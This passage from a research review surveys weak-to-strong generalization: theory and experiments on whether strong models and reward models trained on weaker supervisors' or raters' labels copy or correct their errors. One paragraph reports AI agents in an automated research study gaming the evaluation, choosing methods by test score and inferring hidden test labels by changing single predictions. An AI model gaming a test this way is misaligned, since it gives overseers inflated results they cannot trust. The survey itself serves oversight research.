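where α is the share of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.8, and the student departs from 10% of the labels, its true error is at most 8%. Without any assumption about neighbours, the same figures would only guarantee an error of at most 20%, since every departure from the labels could be a new mistake.

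Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews. A crude rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. A model that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. They instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts sentences into vectors.

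In a single training run, the student could correct the rule's errors on negative reviews and keep those on positive ones. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The researchers had measured c at about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted where to expect an improvement.

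For the path bug, the neighbours of a polished program might be versions of the same code with the comments removed. If raters notice the bug once the comments are gone, a model that mostly ignores comments will learn to give the polished version a lower score too. But if raters miss the bug in every version, all the neighbours have wrong labels, and there are no correct ones nearby to offset them. Adding a single character can also fix a bug, so a model that gives the same score to any two programs that look alike would miss the fix.

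*Trust Functions* (2026) similarly interprets the recent theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

### When the model already has the concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as the different personas in which it could answer. Training is meant to shift the mixture towards one of them. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept, but badly. In the paper's example, the concept is talking like a pirate, and the supervisor is Falcon-7B, a small open model. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

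In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function, and the supervisor follows a distorted copy of the right one. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels, while a second force of strength η holds it near the original model. The student's expected squared error is then at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 B_{\text{supervisor}} + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 B_{\text{original}}$$

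where each B is a squared bias. With η at 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With η at 1, it keeps at least a quarter of the supervisor's and a quarter of the original model's. No setting removes both.

Somerstep and colleagues contrast this result with Charikar's, but the two seem compatible. Their student can learn any linear function, including the supervisor's distorted one. With enough labels and no other constraint, it fits the supervisor exactly. The disagreement between them is then zero, so Charikar's bound doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

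Their alternative is to put some of the supervisor's answers into the strong model's prompt, have it answer the training questions again, and then train it on the new answers. When the prompt contained the pirate examples, GPT-3.5 answered in pirate style and named Paul Newman. In the theory, the error from choosing a wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The model can only choose among concepts it already has, and the supervisor's distorted version of a concept isn't one of them.

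That guarantee assumes that the distortion doesn't point towards any of the model's other concepts. This is doubtful with human raters. A base model plausibly has a concept of answers that look right to people, and examples in which raters chose polished but buggy code would point towards that concept.

### Reward learning in small networks

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) presents the theory closest to reward models. It represents each prompt and answer as a vector of d numbers. The true reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one direction in that space. One direction might stand for correctness and another for clarity. The student is a two-layer network, and pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a smaller space of s dimensions without identifying it. The supervisor is a smaller network that has almost learned one of the directions.

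Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find that direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, however large d is. In their simulation, d was 1,024 and s was 128. Neurons with a good enough start reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect, within 10,000 steps. The student also kept what it had learned about the other direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the full space overwrote much of that knowledge and hadn't converged after 20 million steps.

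This supports the claim that a supervisor's scores can elicit a feature the student only partly learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the student corrects the supervisor. The student's error in finding the direction can't fall below the supervisor's, so the student is better than the supervisor only because it keeps its other abilities.

The theorem also requires the target term to be an even function, meaning it gives the same reward at +2 and −2 along its direction. A reward that rises as answers become more correct is not an even function. The proof also covers only the layer that detects features, not the one that turns them into a score.

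In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the true score depends on one direction and that the supervisor's direction differs somewhat from the true one. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this puts the student close enough to the true direction, training on the supervisor's labels brings it closer. A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing when the number of dimensions is very large, even from correct labels.

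How close the student gets to the truth depends on the supervisor. The theorem's bound on the student's squared distance from the truth approaches a limit of at least $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where φ measures how far the supervisor's bias distorts the training signal and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls towards the truth. The inequality behind the theorem implies that a supervisor inside the region near the truth has a squared distance of at most $\phi^2/\mu^2$, which is at most half that limit. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only over supervisors outside the region.

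The simulations suggest that the gain may also be temporary. The student has the same form as the supervisor, so the supervisor's own direction fits the labels perfectly. Over 2,000 steps, students with a good start quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) also finds that the result depends on when training stops. The networks have a random first layer that never changes, and wider networks count as stronger. For some targets, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so, ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 0.1 gives a student error of 0.01. For other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

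Yao and colleagues also tested how much pretraining matters in real language models. They took hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and trained a final layer on each to judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. Much smaller models supplied the labels. Roughly the first 15 of the 154 Pythia snapshots did not outperform the model that labelled their training data. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off.

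Model snapshots tended to do better with weak labels when a linear classifier could more easily identify the preferred answers from their internal states. This fits the idea that pretraining has to make a concept easy to pick out before training on flawed labels can select it. But the researchers counted the datasets' own preference labels as correct, so a student that shared those labels' errors would have scored well.

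### Why doesn't a strong student simply learn its supervisor?

From a Bayesian point of view, it is puzzling that students ever outperform their supervisors. A strong model can represent more hypotheses than a weak one. If "what the supervisor would say" is among them, it fits the supervisor's labels better than any other hypothesis. Given enough labels, it should become the most probable hypothesis, just as the simulator eventually overtook the translator in the previous section.

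One reason is that skill at a task doesn't make it easy to reproduce someone else's mistakes. A chess grandmaster can recognise a beginner's blunder but may not be able to predict the next one. A student who has an idea of what good chess looks like, but not of how this particular beginner plays, would learn from the beginner's games that good moves are common and that the rest is noise.

A reward model can rank answers better than its raters did, even if it has learned how noisy their labels are. It gives each answer a score, and random errors in a minority of the labels still leave the better answer with the higher score. By contrast, a model that plays a game by sampling moves at the frequencies it has learned would be wrong about as often as its supervisor.

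This explanation fails if the student becomes strong enough. Beginners' blunders have patterns, and a model that has learned enough about beginners will be able to predict them. After that, only limiting the labels' total influence, such as by using a small dataset or stopping training early, can keep the student from imitating its supervisor.

### Does greater capability help?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier theories explain the student's success by some structural advantage. The student may have more capacity than the supervisor or stronger regularization, which discourages complicated fits, or it may stop training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. These explanations, like the guarantees of correction described earlier, all require that the student can't fit the errors, or at least doesn't. Charikar's student lacks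 the features to express them, and Lang's could fit them only by giving neighbours different verdicts. Somerstep's strong model has no concept that matches the supervisor's distortion. The students in Yao's simulations do better than the supervisor only until they have trained for too long.

A more capable base model probably represents correctness more accurately, so a reward model built on it can express something closer to the truth and needs fewer labels to learn it. It may also score answers more consistently when only their wording changes. But it represents more of everything else too, including what people tend to like and what they tend to overlook. In the table of four kinds of program, adding features of this sort only made the student worse, because it could already express the truth without them.

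Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a mistake is harder to detect or to predict. A model can predict that raters will approve the path bug just by recognising tidy code with no obvious fault. Even a weak model can do this, and it will copy the mistake because it can't detect the bug. A stronger model could score by correctness instead. By contrast, slips in long arithmetic are easy to detect by checking the sum, but predicting which sums people get wrong takes a detailed model of how people add. For mistakes like these, extra capability mostly makes a model better able to copy the raters' errors.

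If large reward models satisfy the condition, it is more likely because training stops before they fit the errors than because they can't fit them. That would be consistent with Nemotron-Cascade, where longer training gave worse results, though those results may have been unrelated to rater errors.

Strong models may also be more likely to copy errors from human raters than from the small models used in their place in most of this research. A small model's peculiar mistakes are probably rare in the text a strong model learned from, but human opinions, including mistaken ones, make up a large part of it.

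## What happens when strong models are trained on weaker models' labels?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments with small language models in place of human raters, and most later work has followed the same pattern. Their models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed greatly in size, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

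The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of yes/no questions made from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model has to give the best next move. The third used the human comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

For each task, a small model learned from correct labels on one set of examples and then labelled a second set. The larger model learned only from that second set, using the small model's labels. Except in chess, these labels were probabilities. If the small model gave one answer a 70% chance of being better, training pushed the larger model towards 70% as well.

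On the reward task, the "correct" answer is whatever the human rater chose. PGR on this task therefore measures how well the student predicts human raters after learning from a small model's imperfect predictions of them, and it can't show whether the student has better judgment than the humans.

### Plain fine-tuning works worst on preferences

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts:

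| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

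The reward task had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues left open why. This may be partly because preferences depend on the raters' tastes and instructions as well as on facts. The ceiling model could learn these from thousands of human choices, but a student could learn them only from the labels of a supervisor that had learned them badly.

A student can outperform its supervisor even if the weak labels didn't help it. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games between fairly strong players, so the larger models could already solve some of the puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, though they still did no worse than their supervisors.

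### Signs of copying

Real training stops long before a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly, but Burns and colleagues saw signs that students were moving toward doing so. On the reward task, each student trained on the comparisons once. Accuracy typically rose throughout for students only a little larger than their supervisors, but for much larger students it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the pass.

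The student hadn't seen any comparison twice, so it can't have lost accuracy by memorising individual labels. It was probably learning patterns in its supervisor's judgments, including the mistaken ones. Accuracy could also have fallen because training eroded useful knowledge from pretraining.

Stopping each run at its best point would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on the reward task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that point requires correct labels, which developers wouldn't have in the cases that matter. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 percentage points. The gains from stopping at the best point may also be slightly overstated, because the accuracy measurements were noisy.

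Students also agreed with their supervisors often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose that the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions, the student is right on 76, and the two agree on 80. At least 10 of those agreements must be on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In fact, these figures determine the rest:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
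|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70) | 63 | 7 |
| Supervisor wrong (30) | 13 | 17 |

This student repeats 17 of its supervisor's mistakes, corrects 13 and makes 7 of its own.

Two models can be marked wrong on the same question without one having copied the other. Both may misread a tricky question independently, or the benchmark's answer key may be wrong. The fall in accuracy during training is better evidence that the weak labels do harm, because the same student was more accurate a little earlier. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that strong models overfit to weak supervisors' wrong labels, based on experiments with three model families on two mathematics benchmarks.

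### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did on all three kinds of task, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to learn it. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong for questions the supervisor had got wrong. The trend also held when the researchers compared probabilities instead of final answers. These results suggest that greater capability does not mainly make a model a better imitator, since that would have increased agreement.

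Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited. A simpler explanation is that a larger model already gets more answers right before it is trained on the smaller model's labels, so it starts out disagreeing with more of the smaller model's mistakes.

This can be reconciled with the finding that accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. If a larger student has more knowledge for the weak labels to override, it can lose more accuracy during training and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes at the end.

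The result may not carry over to human raters, whose mistakes, as Burns and colleagues warn, future models will probably find easier to imitate.

### Making the right concept easier to find

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work best when the intended concept is already salient, meaning the student represents it prominently enough for training to pick it out easily, and they tested this in several ways.

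In a test on seven language tasks, the model saw five solved examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so getting them to use the relevant knowledge wasn't hard. Accuracy fell when the weak supervisor labeled the five examples, but for the largest models, prompting was still competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels and sometimes did better.

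For reward models, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tried to make the task more salient to the strong model before using any weak labels. It first trained the base model to predict the text of conversations in the ChatGPT comparison data, including both the preferred and the rejected answers but not which one the rater had chosen. It then trained the model on the weak supervisor's preferences as before.

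This extra training on text raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received it too. Combining it with stopping at the best point brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, close to the results on chess and language tasks. That figure isn't achievable in practice, because choosing the best stopping point requires correct labels. People or stronger models had also written some of the answers in the extra text, so the student may have learned from them what good answers look like.

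Another experiment used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read an answer from a model's internal state, so it is a rough measure of how accessible the information is. The results below are averages over a subset of the language tasks:

| Training of the model | How the researchers obtained its answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | Probe fitted to correct labels | 72% |
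| Weak labels | Probe fitted to correct labels | 78% |
| Correct labels | The model's own output | 82% |

Training the strong model on weak labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to extract, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the model's own output. So the model had some latent knowledge that its output didn't reflect. Because the probe needed correct labels to find this knowledge, the experiment measures it but doesn't show how to use it without them.

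Yao and colleagues found a close link between probe accuracy and success with weak labels in their model snapshots. For Pythia-6.9B on a dataset about harmless answers, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. It was a better predictor than pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model has probably read questions much like the test questions, along with people's answers, which could make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing two image networks that had been pretrained without any labels. They trained only a final linear layer of each network, using labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The two networks reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58% and 42% respectively. This suggests that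 weak labels can elicit a model's knowledge of categories even if it has never seen them named.

### Replications on open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, two open models from different companies. All the models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, so there was no gap to measure. PGR was positive on the other 21. EleutherAI's standard runs weren't quite plain fine-tuning because they added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, but the term had little effect at this scale.

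In one follow-up experiment, the team had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the new labels. If the student had corrected some of the supervisor's errors, the fresh copy would learn from better labels. Two rounds of relabeling and retraining brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already elicit nearly everything these models know about the tasks.

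The gains may come partly from the supervisor's knowledge, not just from what the student already knew. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% because the two models know different things, which it calls complementary knowledge. The study used a setup like EleutherAI's, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. If this explanation is right, a student that outperforms its supervisor may have learned from the correct labels as well as resisted the wrong ones.

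### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

In the most detailed recent test with reward models, from 2026, Le and colleagues used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion to supervise one with 8 billion. They used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each run, they trained both the supervisor and the student on a single dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two in its category.

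Here are the accuracies for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B student, plain training on weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

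The plain student did slightly better than its supervisor on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than chance. Le and colleagues conclude that success on the source dataset can hide poor transfer to others. Gains on one dataset did not reliably predict gains on another. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback outperformed its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset, by 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and by only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

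The complete results are less discouraging than that conclusion suggests. In 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, the plain students outperformed their supervisors 22 times, tied once and lost once by 0.04 points. They did worse on their own source datasets, where three of the six Qwen students scored below their supervisors.

Weak labels also explain only a small part of the poor transfer. On unfamiliar datasets, the plain students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than an 8B model trained on the target dataset's own labels. Models trained on the source dataset's own labels were 5.2 points less accurate than that 8B model, so the weak labels account for about 1.2 of the 6.4 points.

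Most of the remaining shortfall probably arises because the datasets' labels follow different standards. HelpSteer3 records human preferences, while UltraFeedback derives its preferences from GPT-4's ratings. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, compared with 34% in RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets. A student that has copied no mistakes can still score badly on a new dataset if the labels there follow a different standard from the ones it was trained on.

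### Keeping the student close to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards that dataset's peculiarities. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving too far:

$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda D$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the ordinary loss on the weak labels. The penalty $D$ is the average squared difference between the final-layer states of the student and a frozen copy of the pretrained model on the same answers, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The frozen copy isn't needed after training.

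On unfamiliar datasets, ANCHOR reduced the average drop in score caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It did better than plain training in 18 of the 24 tests. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR, compared with 59.4% for both plain training and the supervisor. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this.

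Simpler ways of restraining the student gave part of the benefit. In the Llama runs on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised the student's lead over its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 points to 3.8, compared with 8.2 for ANCHOR. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the representations worked better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but only about half as well on Anthropic Helpful. The weakest of the three penalty strengths tested worked best, so letting the student change a little seems useful.

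Accuracy may fall during training partly because the student loses knowledge, and not only because it copies its supervisor's mistakes. Le and colleagues used correct labels to fit the same kind of linear probe to their HelpSteer3 models. The probe identified the preferred answer in 75.2% of pairs for the anchored student but only 71.1% for the plain one. If the plain student had merely learned to output its supervisor's mistakes, the probe could still have done just as well on it. Le and colleagues don't claim to have proved that drift in the representations is the only cause of the fall in accuracy.

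This doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues' finding that weak labels made correct answers easier to read, because Burns and colleagues compared the student with an untrained base model, while Le and colleagues compared two ways of training the student.

### When PGR stops being informative

The accuracies behind some of Le and colleagues' PGRs show how misleading the ratio can be:

| Models and source dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | Gain in points | PGR |
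|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 79.34% | 75.74% | 1.71 | 32% |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 89.28% | 90.83% | 4.91 | 146% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF, with a confidence loss | 87.97% | 88.05% | 89.20% | 1.23 | 1,537.5% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 79.23% | 72.68% | −3.06 | −88% |

The student with a PGR of 1,537.5% gained less than the one with 32%. The first student's supervisor scored only 0.08 points below the ceiling model, a difference of about one pair in a test set of 1,222. Repeated runs of the same model typically differed by several times that much. If the ceiling model had scored 0.2 points lower, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,000%.

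The smaller figures also call for caution. Plain Llama students had PGRs between 32% and 146%, far above the 10% Burns and colleagues typically found for reward models, but these are shares of gaps only 2 to 5 points wide. Le and colleagues also started from models already trained as assistants, which may have made human preferences salient, much as the extra ChatGPT text did.

A PGR above 100% means the student outperformed the ceiling model. This is possible because the ceiling model learned from the dataset's own labels, which contain errors. A supervisor's probabilities can average out some of the random errors, so the student may get less noisy labels than the ceiling model did.

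*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports something similar for chat models that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of the human preferences in four online advice communities, then labelled the rest to train models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. An automatic judge preferred the resulting models to a common baseline 55.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels. The difference is small, and the judge is also a preference model, so it may share some of the small model's preferences.

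### A harder test

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a larger gap between the weak and strong models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat labelling preference data for Qwen3-4B-Base. The tests included both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the weak labels. Their best PGR was 23%, so getting a strong model to outperform its weak supervisor on preferences was difficult even for people trying to do it.

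A team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then raised PGR to 97% in five days, using methods that mostly reweight or correct the weak labels. The agents could submit predictions and see their scores as often as they liked, so they chose their methods partly by test score. Some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers later took a method that had reached 78% and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, with preference data and training systems that Anthropic uses for its own products. Accuracy improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

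## Which kinds of label error does a strong model copy?

In most of the experiments so far, small language models supplied the labels, so the errors in those labels were the kind that small models make. Human raters make different errors, which may be easier or harder to predict. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by building artificial supervisors that were equally accurate but wrong about different questions.

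### Equal accuracy, different errors

One experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that a model has to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers recorded the internal state of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on each question as a long list of numbers, then trained linear classifiers on these lists to act as supervisors and students. The supervisors saw only the first part of each list while the student saw all of it, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions to train the student.

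The students barely improved on their supervisors. The students also agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of their supervisors' errors.

The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the error rate was the same as before. This time the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. The errors followed no pattern, so they largely cancelled out.

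A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of one of the original supervisors. The student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips. For example, if a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and random flips reverse a fifth of its labels, 68% of the labels are correct. A student that averages out the flips and copies everything else gets back to 80%. It is then 12 points more accurate than its labels, but it hasn't corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes. A reward model that is more accurate than its raters' labels may likewise have only averaged out random errors.

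### Flipping chosen labels

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on labels with deliberate errors. They took correct labels for several language tasks and flipped enough of them to match a small model's error rate.

| Labels flipped | What a student must learn to reproduce the errors |
|---|---|
| Random questions | No general rule works, so it would have to memorise individual questions |
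| Questions with the longest prompts | Reverse the answer if the prompt is long |
| Questions with the shortest prompts | Reverse the answer if the prompt is short |
| Questions on which the ceiling model was least confident | Reverse the answer on questions that are hard for a strong model |
| Questions the ceiling model got right with the most confidence | Reverse the answer on questions that are easy for a strong model |

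PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although they all had the same error rate. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

Nothing in ordinary text suggests that long questions should get the wrong answer, so the student can't have learned this rule in pretraining. It apparently learned the rule quickly because length is easy to detect. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects a wrong label if similar examples have correct ones. A paraphrase of a long question is usually long too, so its label is probably also wrong and doesn't help the student correct the error.

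When Burns and colleagues added random errors to a small supervisor model's labels, the students trained on those labels imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak supervisor's verdict to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The strong model could then match its supervisor by reading one word. Average PGR fell from roughly 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, even though the weak labels and their error rate hadn't changed and the strong model presumably still knew as much about the questions.

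A reward model's input never includes the rater's verdict alongside the answer, so this result shows an extreme case and doesn't predict how reward models behave in practice. But tidy comments that reliably make raters favor an answer would be a weaker version of the same cue.

### Swapped preferences in reward models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors on reward models directly. Wu used 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of them, and trained two reward models, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2 (2 billion). The table gives some of the results:

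| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained without swaps | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely changes at first because it only measures which answer scores higher, not by how much. The earlier pair had 88% support for the better answer and a gap of 2 points. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, support for the better answer falls to 73% and the gap to 1 point. At 30%, the gap is 0.6 points. The better answer stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. In Wu's experiments, the average gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

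A model trained on less reliable labels ought to be less confident, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily a fault. The changed rankings are more worrying. When 10% of the labels were swapped, 11.3% of the rankings changed but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, though, and "right" means only that the model agreed with the dataset's label.

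Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the choices with the model trained without swaps. The benefit shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and was gone at 50%. The models trained on swapped labels still gave their chosen answers higher scores when there were more answers to choose from, so their own scores didn't reveal the loss.

Random label errors can make a model rely more on length, even though they contain no pattern to copy. When half the labels were swapped, the model's scores hardly differed between answers, which may be why the ordinary correlation with length fell. But the order of the scores still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The model can't have learned this from the labels, because at that swap rate long answers lose as often as they win. More likely, the pretrained network already distinguishes long answers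 from short ones, and that distinction determines the order when the labels provide no better guide.

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on the score gap within each pair. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns. The result is surprising because the loss gives most weight to labels that contradict a confident score. It also comes from a single dataset, so it needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

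### Would raters notice a swapped choice?

Wu swapped labels because of an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the worker had chosen.

The workers reported the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). One worker had chosen an answer linking Lucifer, the "morning star", to Venus. The worker was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". But only 21% of the explanations drew on the substituted answer, while 34.5% matched the original choice and most of the rest were too vague to match either.

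The experiment suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly and might choose differently on another day. In a reward model's training data, those differences would be random error, unless whatever causes them also favours some kinds of answer over others. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Ordinary rating has no hidden swaps, and the experiment made its swap easy to miss by showing one answer at a time.

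### What students inherit from different supervisors

If a student copies only the errors it can predict, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai work this out for the linear students described earlier, which inherit only the part of a supervisor's error that they can represent. Consider two supervisors whose errors are unrelated to each other:

| Supervisor | Error the student can represent | Other error | Supervisor's total error | Error added to the student |
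|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.1 |

Supervisor A is about nine times as accurate as B, but its labels raise the student's error ten times as much. The usual rule for averaging their labels weights each supervisor in inverse proportion to its own error, so A gets 90% of the weight and the student's error rises by 0.81. The best weights give B 91% and raise the student's error by only 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the usual rule can be worse than the best weights by an arbitrarily large factor.

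Finding the best weights requires some correct labels, not just unlabelled data. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their labels differ, not on the size of the student's representation. If the theory carries over to real reward models, a developer with three groups of raters might need only a modest set of carefully checked comparisons.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how similar each supervisor was to its student before training, to see whether similarity predicted the student's gain. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

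### Errors that come from a shortcut

A supervisor may also make mistakes because it has learned a shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert, so a supervisor may partly judge by the background. It then has trouble with exceptions, such as a cow in a desert.

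Their theory compares the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, $a$, with the share in the pictures it labels for the student, $b$. In the simplest case, the student and supervisor represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the student has unlimited labels, and half the test pictures are exceptions. Leaving out a common factor, the errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (0.5 - a)^2 m \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (b - a)^2 m$$

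where $p$ measures how much background detail the supervisor's features contain and $m$ measures how distinct the exceptions are. With $p = 3$, $m = 50$ and $a = 0.4$, the supervisor's error is 3.5. If the student's pictures also contain 40% exceptions, its error is 1. If they contain only 10%, its error is 5.5, and more labels won't bring it below the supervisor's.

The researchers found the same pattern with pretrained image networks on four datasets, training only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from data with few exceptions, students outperformed it on data with equally few exceptions. The students' lead shrank as the share of exceptions in their data rose towards half.

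Balanced data doesn't necessarily help the student, because a supervisor that relies on backgrounds probably mislabels many of the exceptions. Adding more exceptions therefore also adds more systematic errors. By analogy, giving raters more programs that look polished but contain bugs won't help a reward model if the raters still miss the bugs.

### When the model produces the answers

A reward model learns to predict labels for existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers itself, so it can also learn to produce the kinds of answers that are rewarded by mistake. Many developers train reasoning models this way with an automatic checker, which scores a final answer 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Experiments with these checkers involve neither a reward model nor human raters, so they are only indirect evidence of whether reward models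 copy errors.

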